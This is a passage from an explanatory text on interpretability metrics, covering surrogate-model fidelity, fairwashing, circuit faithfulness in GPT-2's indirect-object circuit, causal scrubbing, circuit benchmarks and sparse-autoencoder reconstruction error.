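Here f is the model, g is the surrogate, and μ is the distribution of test inputs, which the analyst has to choose. D is 0 when f and g always agree. Burger's skill score, 1 − D(g)/D(r), is a completeness score with a simple reference predictor r as its baseline and a perfect predictor as its ceiling.

In the first of three experiments, Burger trained a network on two crescents of points and picked 50 targets where its predicted probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. Burger fitted a local surrogate around each target using 3,000 random variations and tested it on 4,500 new ones. The reference predictor always gave the network's average probability.

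| Distance from the target | Share of test inputs | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.79 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.74 |

The surrogates did worst close to the cases they were supposed to explain. The overall figure doesn't show this because most test inputs were far from the target. At the targets, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. Borderline applicants are probably harder cases than most, but they are also people for whom a small change could reverse the decision.

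Test inputs may also describe people who couldn't exist. In a second experiment, Burger added random noise to census records that included capital gains and capital losses, neither of which can be negative. About 73% of the resulting records were impossible. When someone has zero for both, noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative 75% of the time. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help. Fidelity measured on such records is mostly how well the stand-in matches the model on impossible inputs.

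Burger tried LIME's own settings on a different set of census features. Only 0.2% of the records they produced were impossible, but many were unusual. Burger then tested the surrogates on real people similar to each target. The squared disagreement was 0.0172 for LIME's surrogates and 0.0064 for surrogates fitted to resampled real records. The two procedures differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the gap.

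Surrogates can also fail to match the original model when inputs differ from the training data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) tested simplified versions of transformers on tasks such as code completion. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input, but less well on inputs that differed systematically from the training data. In some cases only the original model handled the new inputs well, and in others the simplified version handled them better.

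Matching the model's mistakes is another hard test for a surrogate, because when the model is right, the surrogate can match it just by being right too. Gao and colleagues' 16-variable rules gave the same wrong answer in only 66.2% of the 281 test cases that the classifiers got wrong. An auditor looking for mistakes would care most about these cases, but they barely affect average fidelity when the classifier is usually right.

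*Position* (2026), which calls for a science of how AI models change during training, recommends testing explanations on inputs where the supposed mechanism still works but possible shortcuts fail. To rule out the postcode shortcut in the bank's model, the analyst would test the explanation on rich and poor applicants from the same postcode.

### Rudin's objection and the COMPAS dispute

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should not rely on surrogates for high-stakes decisions. Her reasoning is that an explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and if people can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can't trust any of them, or the model. She also argues that a surrogate that matches a model's predictions almost perfectly may use completely different features, so it may predict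 the model's decision correctly but give the wrong reason for it.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. In Rudin's account, the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to imitate COMPAS, found that race helped predict the scores after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and it may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

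For example, suppose scores fall steeply with age in the early twenties and then level off. A linear model would underestimate the scores of the youngest defendants. If Black defendants in the data are younger on average, adding race to the linear model would correct some of that error, so race would get a nonzero coefficient even though the original model never used it.

This doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. Scores that correlate with race through other features can still be unfair, and because the formula is secret, outsiders can't look up whether it includes race. But the example does show that a surrogate's coefficients are weak evidence about which features a model uses. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

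Burger's third experiment supports Rudin's point about features. Burger used surrogate models to explain a random forest's predictions for 250 people, with several versions of the data near each person. The surrogates' squared disagreement with the forest stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066 even when Burger shuffled the values of some or all features between records. But the feature with the largest coefficient changed in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when Burger only drew a new sample.

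Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found something similar when they used language models as surrogates for one another. They had eleven models answer 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how each model's odds of answering "yes" changed. For the typical pair, one model accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's odds, but only 45% of the variation in how deletions changed those odds. Part of this gap arises because models that answer correctly tend to agree, whatever they rely on. The gap narrowed among questions with the same correct answer and reversed when both models were right.

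### What an imperfect surrogate is good for

People who use surrogates can reply that a known error rate is acceptable for some purposes. For example, the three rules work well for forecasting how many loans the bank will make, because their errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Rudin's 10% argument is also weaker when someone can run the model. The bank can compare the rules with the model's decision on every application, so it knows which 500 the rules get wrong. A rejected applicant who sees only the rules cannot do this. Rudin's point about features is harder to answer, because the comparison doesn't show when the rules match the model's decision for the wrong reason.

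Researchers can treat whatever a surrogate suggests as a hypothesis and test it on the model. In Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree, one branch classed patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several apparently unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor recently and might have received advice on preventing diabetes. The researchers confirmed the pattern in both the data and the forest that the tree stood in for. A clinic that used the forest to decide who needs preventive care might have wrongly passed over these patients.

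Gao and colleagues tested their rules by deleting the words that counted as a rule's strongest evidence and checking whether the classifier's output moved in the direction the rule predicted. It did so 12 percentage points more often than when they deleted the same number of random words. The rules therefore identify some of what the classifiers respond to, although deleting a word can change several variables at once.

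In a more demanding test of whether this kind of audit finds faults, Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 of their 32 stroke models. Some flaws made the predicted risk too low for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value. GPT-6 Astra audited each flawed model three times without being told about the flaw, and found it in 69 of 72 attempts. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects.

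The audits also produced many other reports of problems. Of the 1,089 that the researchers could check, 15% described something the researchers could not find in the model, and many more described real but small effects. The instructions listed the three types of problem to look for, and a simple script the researchers wrote for those types found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra worked by querying the models rather than reading its finished surrogates, so the result is better evidence for the value of being able to run a model than for the value of surrogates alone.

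For high-stakes decisions, Rudin prefers a model simple enough to need no surrogate. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules based on age, sex and number of past offenses were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Whether a bank should replace its model with its surrogate is a separate question, because the surrogate would decide differently on some applicants.

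### Surrogates chosen to look fair

A company facing a lawsuit might want a surrogate that makes its model look good rather than one that imitates it accurately. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines rationalization as finding an interpretable surrogate that is fairer than the model it imitates, and fairwashing as using such a surrogate to give the false impression that the model is fair.

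In the loan example, a small residual can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose half of the 10,000 applicants are women, and the model approves 95% of men and 85% of women. The rules could approve 90% of each group by refusing 250 men the model approves and approving 250 women it refuses. They would still agree with the model 95% of the time, and equally often for men and women, but the model's ten-point gap would be missing from their decisions. In general, a surrogate can change the gap between two groups by up to its residual divided by the smaller group's share of the applicants. Here that is 5% / 0.5, or ten points.

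Aïvodji and colleagues wrote an algorithm, LaundryML, that searches for short lists of if-then rules with a low value of:

(1 − β) × share of decisions mismatched + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favorable predictions. A larger β puts more emphasis on looking fair, and a larger λ favors shorter lists. For each dataset, the researchers tried 12 settings and generated 50 lists per setting. They kept only lists with at most half the model's unfairness, then picked the one with the highest fidelity.

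A model that used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 had an unfairness of 0.13 between men and women. The rule list LaundryML chose to explain it had an unfairness of 0.058 and agreed with the model's predictions 90.8% of the time (its fidelity). Some of that agreement is easy to get, because most people in the data earn less than $50,000. For a model that predicted reoffending, unfairness between racial groups was 0.17 in the model and 0.080 in LaundryML's rule list, but the list's fidelity was only 74.8%.

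The researchers also used the algorithm to justify individual decisions. They took women whom the income model had predicted to be low earners and who were in a region of the data where the model treated men and women differently. For each woman, LaundryML found a local surrogate that gave the same prediction and showed no unfairness among similar people.

A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), reports surrogates with less than half the original models' unfairness on four datasets. Fidelity stayed above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit card default. The credit result is less striking because those models had an unfairness of at most 0.04, so there was little to hide. The surrogates did about as well on people whose data was not used to build them, so testing on fresh inputs would not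 usually expose the manipulation. Many also matched other models trained on the same task, so a company could keep using the same misleading explanation after updating its model.

A surrogate's high fidelity is therefore poor evidence that it accurately reflects the model's fairness. The 2021 paper proposes reporting the whole range of unfairness among surrogates with similar fidelity. If the range is wide, whoever chooses the surrogate can largely choose how fair the model appears. The range was wider for the income data than for the reoffending data. An auditor who has the model's actual decisions can avoid the problem by comparing approval rates directly.

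## How much of a behavior does a circuit inside the network account for?

Unlike a surrogate, a circuit is part of the model, so researchers can test it by running it with the rest of the network ablated. The residual is the part of the model's behavior that the circuit alone doesn't reproduce. The most studied circuit in any language model is in GPT-2 small, a model with about 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019.

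### A circuit that picks the right name

After the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced the behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Each layer has 12 heads, and each head moves information from some positions in the text to others.

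In their account, some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Other heads use this to turn later heads' attention away from "John". These later heads, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues used logits to measure how well the model does the task. Logits are the scores a language model gives to every possible next word, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

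logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

If the logit difference is d, the model assigns "Mary" e^d times the probability of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

### Faithfulness, circuit completeness and minimality

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences that have the same structure but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average keeps what these sentences have in common, such as their grammar, and removes information about which name appears twice. If F(M) is the full model's average logit difference and F(C) is the circuit's, then:

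faithfulness = F(C) / F(M) = 3.10 / 3.56 ≈ 87%

This has the same form as a completeness score. The baseline is a logit difference of 0, which means no preference between the names, and the full model replaces the best achievable predictor.

The 26 heads reached 87% with all the MLPs still running. When the researchers removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The score therefore measures how much of the behavior survives when only the other attention heads are removed.

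A faithful circuit can also omit working parts of the mechanism. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. In an extreme case, a network might contain two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. Each would be 100% faithful, but someone who knew about only one of them would wrongly expect the behavior to disappear if that one were ablated.

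Wang and colleagues therefore added two more criteria. One is circuit completeness, which is a different idea from the completeness score. It requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when they lose the same components. For every set K of components in the circuit, this number should be small:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

There are too many sets to check them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But when the researchers built sets one component at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The faithfulness score is also 87%, but this is a coincidence.

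The other criterion, minimality, requires every component v to contribute something. For each v there should be some set K that makes this number large:

minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every component changed the result by at least 1% of the model's logit difference, although some did little more than that.

A smaller circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. It omits the backup heads and some heads that push against the correct name. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's, a gap of about 3%, so it is more faithful than the larger circuit. But removing heads at random was enough to show that it was incomplete.

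### How the test changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the 87% depends heavily on how researchers run the test, as well as on the circuit. They identified six choices that anyone who tests a circuit by ablation has to make.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the network | Layers, attention heads, neurons or learned features | Attention heads |
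| What to ablate | A component's whole output, one connection, or a full path from input to output | Whole outputs |
| What to put in its place | Zeros, noise, an average, or the signal from another input | An average |
| Where in the text | Every position or only specified ones | Specified positions |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a normal prompt, or restore it in an altered one | Destroy |
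| Which set | The circuit or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

The second choice, whether to ablate components or connections, matters because every later component can read what an earlier one adds to the internal state. Ablating a component's output therefore affects every later component, while ablating a connection changes only what one of them receives. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

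They then retested the IOI circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole outputs raised the score substantially. With the positions specified as before, the median was well above 100%, even though this version best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit. Ablating at every position lowered the score, as did replacing signals with those from another sentence instead of an average, although this second drop was statistically clear only when they ablated whole outputs. Averaging over more sentences raised the score.

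A score above 100% means that the logit difference in favor of "Mary" is larger in the circuit than in the full model. This can happen because some components shift the logits toward the wrong name, so ablating them increases the difference. Wang and colleagues found heads that reliably lower the correct name's logit, and suggested that these might reduce overconfidence when the model is wrong. A score below 0% means that the circuit gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary".

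Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer built by hand to calculate what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that signal with the one from another input changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros destroys the information, so the connection belongs in the circuit only under the second kind of ablation. Three search algorithms had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit on such models. All three recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined "correct" with the same kind of ablation as the algorithms.

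For the IOI task, replacing signals with zeros suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, while replacing them with averages suits one who wants to explain only the choice between names. Because a circuit's score depends on the replacement method, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) report six checks instead of one score in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

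### Averages and single prompts

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. One could also calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 4 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 2.25 / 2.55, or 88%. Dividing first gives 80% and 500%, which average 290%. The second prompt dominates this average because the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, so a small difference between the circuit and the full model becomes a huge percentage.

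On the real data, dividing first also gave substantially higher scores. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, the middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points. Prompts scored higher when the repeated name comes first ("John and Mary ... John") than when it comes second.

Very high and very low scores can therefore cancel out to give a good average, much as the loan rules approve the right number of applicants while getting 500 decisions wrong. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, and other researchers have searched for prompts on which published circuits fail.

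### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests whether a set of components is enough to produce a behavior, but not whether a researcher has correctly described what each component does. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, introduced a way to test both in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

Suppose the bank's model is a neural network, and an analyst thinks it refuses anyone who has heavy debts or has missed a payment. Under the analyst's hypothesis, component A records whether debts are heavy, component B records whether the applicant has missed a payment, component D combines the two, and component C has no effect. Ana has heavy debts and no missed payments. Ben has heavy debts and two missed payments. When the analyst runs the model on Ana's application, they can replace A's activation with the one from Ben's, because A should record the same thing for both. They can't do the same for B, because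 only Ben has missed payments. C's activation can come from any applicant, and so can any information about missed payments that reaches A. A program makes all the permitted swaps at once, choosing at random among the eligible applicants, and repeats this for many applications. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before. Any drop in performance measures how much the model relies on things that the hypothesis omits or describes wrongly.

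Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They set 100% as the model's normal loss (a measure of its error) and 0% as its loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs. One claim named three attention heads that pass the important information to the output, and two other claims described how those heads get that information. The first claim recovered 88% of performance when combined with one of the other two, 84% when combined with the other, and 72% when combined with both. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

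The 72% sounds better than it is because the baseline is weak. About 26% of the test strings were balanced, so someone who gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of about 0.57. After the swaps, the model's loss was 1.22, partly because the model is extremely confident and each mistake therefore adds a lot to its loss.

Causal scrubbing was more useful for improving a hypothesis. Redwood Research also studied how a two-layer model continues a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. The standard explanation recovered only 35% of the model's performance, while a revised hypothesis that included several additional routes through the network recovered 86%.

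The method can still pass a false hypothesis. If the applicants with heavy debts were exactly the ones who had missed a payment, the permitted swaps would be the same whether A recorded heavy debts or missed payments. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that it was still the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but that it had given mediocre results on the IOI task. He said the negative results led Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability a few months later. He also doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy.

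### Scoring circuits of every size

Faithfulness usually rises with the size of the circuit, and the whole network is always 100% faithful to itself. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore compare methods for finding circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. They define faithfulness as:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. They plot f against k, the share of connections in the circuit, and calculate two areas:

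CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and methods score well by finding components that help with the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. The best score is 0, and methods score well when their circuits match the full model, including its components that hurt performance.

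If f were 1.4 over half the range of sizes and 0.6 over the other half, CPR would be 1.0, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD would be 0.4. Measuring a residual requires CMD, because CPR rises when a circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the model does.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition among three teams on this benchmark. The table shows the best scores among their entries and the existing methods. Llama 3.1 8B is a Meta model with eight billion parameters.

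| Task and model | CMD of random circuits | Best CMD | Best CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 2.43 |
| IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 2.39 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Questions about an object's color, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 1.87 |
| Easier school science, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 1.04 |
| Harder school science, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

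The best CPR and the best CMD for a task can come from different circuits. CMD is always at least the distance between CPR and 1, so a series of circuits with a CPR of 2.43 must have a CMD of at least 1.43.

The near-perfect CMD scores mostly reflect large circuits, because circuits with more than 10% of the connections account for 90% of the area. A method can therefore score well even if its smallest circuits, which are the easiest to understand, reproduce little of the behavior. The scores are worst on the science questions, the most realistic task. Every model compared is far smaller than those that leading AI companies now deploy.

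Matching the output is also easier than finding the right connections. Mueller and colleagues trained a network to do the IOI task with a known circuit. The best method in the 2025 comparison scored 0.81 at identifying the circuit's connections, which means it ranked a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above one from outside it 81% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

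Researchers often use faithfulness to choose among candidate circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing this way finds the circuit that best reproduces the model's behavior. The study compared circuits of the same size, since a larger one can do better just by keeping more of the network.

The main faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. The behavior score was the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the model, even when the model was wrong. For a task about comparing years, the behavior score was the share of valid answers instead. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score has the lower behavior score.

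The candidates came from four search methods. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to small changes. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table covers four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI. In ordinary resampling, the replacement signals come from another prompt.

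| Search method | Misranked, resampling | Average loss | Misranked, zeros | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The losses are the percentage points of behavior that a researcher would give up by choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness score in a misranked pair. Under ordinary resampling, the average loss is small, and choosing at random would misrank about half of the untied pairs. Faithfulness is therefore informative, but it is unreliable for choosing between circuits of similar quality. Two other common faithfulness scores, one based on the logit difference, had similar error rates.

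Some disagreement is unavoidable because one score compares probabilities and the other compares answers, but the errors can also be serious. Geng and colleagues made candidate circuits by swapping parts of published circuits for other parts of the network. On the year task, 4.4% of pairs were misranked with resampling and 53.4% with zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit with the better score did worse on behavior by an average of 25.5 points.

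Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit still compute normally during a test, but some of their inputs have been replaced. One circuit may be less affected by the replacements than another without being a better account of how the intact model works.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts and meant a loss of at least half a point of behavior. They left both circuits unchanged but restored the full model's original signals on some connections outside them. This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections, typically 17 individual connections, was enough to reverse it.

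The researchers tried up to 50 random selections of connections for each pair and counted a success only if the same selection worked on both the original and new prompts. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the errors. It doesn't show that they cause 96% of all misrankings, because the pairs were not a random sample and restored signals can supply information that a circuit would not compute itself. A weakness of the behavior score is that measuring it also requires replacing signals outside the circuit.

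### Untested connections and different inputs

Search methods often return a list of connections, but researchers commonly test a larger set, keeping all outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection on the list. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured the effect of this practice on five open Pythia models. The models had to continue a sequence of random words that had appeared earlier in the text. For example, after A B C D, some other words, and then A B C again, the model should produce D.

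The researchers ran ACDC on words from four frequency ranges and on a mixture, then took the connections shared by all five circuits as the core. Keeping every outgoing connection raised the core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest. Most of the core's apparent success in the largest model therefore came from connections outside it. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, many published circuits also fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary for a behavior, such as the statistical tests that *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied to six of them.

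Circuit size also affects these comparisons. In the four larger Pythia models, ACDC kept about 3% to 12% of the connections and recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy. EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2% to 15%, although EAP-IG has some of the best CMD scores on MIB. MIB uses different tasks and models, but we would expect this weakness in a score that gives so little weight to small circuits.

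The circuits varied greatly from one run to the next. In the largest model, three runs on words from the same frequency range shared only 21% to 27% of their connections. Yet each circuit was about as accurate on another run's test data as on its own. Connections that appeared for only one frequency range also improved accuracy on the other ranges, 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Méloux and colleagues had found many equally good circuits in tiny networks, and these results extend the finding to real language models.

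The tests can detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed that the transformers used different components for each rule. When they applied the same analysis, they found circuits that differed in both structure and behavior.

A circuit can still fail to account for some of the behavior when the inputs change. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers suggest that this is because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the common-word circuits. The pattern did not appear in a second task, subject-verb agreement, so it may be specific to the first task, copying.

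### The missing 13%

The 13% missing from the IOI circuit's score is a shortfall in the average logit difference, not the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. At the average logit difference, the full model makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and the circuit makes it about 22 times as likely, so both would answer "Mary". When Geng and colleagues tested the published circuit with ordinary resampling, it gave the same answer as the model on 99% of their prompts.

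The gap also doesn't show how much of the mechanism is missing. If some omitted heads raised the logit difference in favor of the right name by a total of 2.46 and others lowered it by 2.00, the net gap would still be 0.46. The 13% would then greatly understate how much the omitted heads matter. Some of the gap may also come from the ablation, which gives the circuit's heads inputs they don't normally receive. Other reasonable tests give the same circuit a score above 100%, so we can't treat the 13% as a fixed quantity that finding the right component would explain.

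The score also applies only to sentences like those in the test. Wang and colleagues predicted that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, so both names appeared twice. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. This result is evidence that the circuit captures something real about the model. But some of the circuit's heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the explanation did not cover, and the 87% doesn't measure how well the circuit would reproduce the model's behavior on these passages.

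## How much of a model's internal state do learned features capture?

The IOI circuit consists of attention heads, and one head can carry many kinds of information. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to get smaller pieces that are easier to name. An SAE is a network that rebuilds activations using a few features at a time from a large learned dictionary. Whatever it fails to rebuild is a residual of the model's internal state.

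An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and calculates how strongly each feature is active, with most features at zero. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. With strengths f₁, f₂, … and directions d₁, d₂, …, every activation splits into a part that the features account for and an error vector:

x = (constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …) + error

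Training minimizes the error while keeping the number of active features low. Nobody chooses the concepts in advance. People or language models name the features afterwards, usually by reading texts that activate them.

Suppose the bank's model is a neural network and one of its activations is (3, 4, 1). The dictionary has a "heavy debts" feature along (1, 0, 0) and a "missed payments" feature along (0, 1, 0). With strengths of 3 and 4, these features add up to (3, 4, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0, 1). The third number might represent job tenure, for which the dictionary has no feature. Real activations are much longer. GPT-2's have 768 numbers, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) rebuilds them from a dictionary of 3,072 features, with at most 64 active at a time.

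### Measuring the error

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, and x̄ is the average activation:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. One minus the FVU is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). The FVE is a completeness score whose naive predictor always outputs the average activation and whose ceiling is a perfect reconstruction.

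Papers define this measure differently, which can change the number. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) divides by the average of ‖x‖² instead, which makes the naive predictor a list of zeros. Zeros are never a better guess than the average, so the same error gives an equal or smaller fraction. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) uses the variance of the error, which leaves out any error that is the same for every activation.

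A low FVU doesn't establish that the SAE has found the features the model uses. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly using just one active feature for each. Such a dictionary would leave no residual but provide no insight, like the analyst's list of all 10,000 loan decisions.

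Finite dictionaries can have a similar problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features. In the simplest setting, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features; one of them found only three of the 3,200. The fourth design found 99.9% of the features in that setting, but only 43% in a harder one. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance while missing nearly all the true features. SAEs for real models often explain more than 67% of the variance, so this result doesn't directly estimate how badly they do.

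FVU also counts every error of the same length equally, even if later layers use some of the missing information and ignore the rest. To find out how much the error matters for the output, researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction and let the model continue. They then measure the change in cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token (word or word fragment) that actually comes next. A common summary is:

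loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" means the loss after replacing the whole activation with zeros. This baseline is very weak because zeroing the activation removes almost everything the model has computed so far. Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 12, and a poor reconstruction gives a loss of 3. The reconstruction recovers 90% of the loss, yet the typical probability of the correct token falls from about 14% to 5%.

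Gao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a more demanding comparison in 2024. Language models trained with more computing power have lower losses, so they estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model with the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. An SAE with 16 million features, inserted into GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to replacing the activations with zeros, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

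Both figures describe the same gap. The 10% figure may make it sound worse than it is, because loss falls slowly as computing power grows, so a tenfold difference in training compute can mean a modest difference in loss. Outsiders can calculate the 10% figure only if they know how loss depends on computing power for that family of models. The increase in loss is easier to check and doesn't depend on a baseline.

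Like accuracy against true labels, cross-entropy loss doesn't measure a residual directly, because it compares the model's predictions with real text. Gao and colleagues therefore also compared the output probabilities before and after the replacement using KL divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

### One direction can hide the rest

In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first in a text, have enormous values in a few dimensions of their activations. These massive activations attract attention from other positions, largely regardless of the text's subject. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so a few extreme tokens can account for nearly all of it. In the middle layers of ten models that Delisle and Tan tested, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction.

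An SAE can therefore achieve an excellent FVU by rebuilding that one direction and doing poorly on everything else. Let w be the direction's share of the variance. The error along the direction is at right angles to the rest of the error, so the squared lengths add up and the FVU splits in two:

FVU = w × (FVU along the direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside it)

The SAEs rebuilt the direction almost perfectly, and less than 0.3% of their total error lay along it. We can therefore drop the first term:

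FVU outside the direction ≈ FVU × 1 / (1 − w)

For example, suppose the total variance is 1,000, of which 990 lies along one direction and 10 lies elsewhere. An SAE reconstructs the variance along that direction perfectly and leaves an error of 3 elsewhere. Its FVU is 3/1,000, so it explains 99.7% of the variance, but it misses 3/10, or 30%, of the variance outside the direction. The correction gives the same result: w is 0.99, so the factor is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and 100 × 0.3% = 30%.

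For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, w was 99.888%, so the correction was about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside w unexplained. The table shows five of the models and how much each one's loss increases when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

| Model | Variance along one direction | FVU | FVU outside that direction | Increase in loss |
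|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

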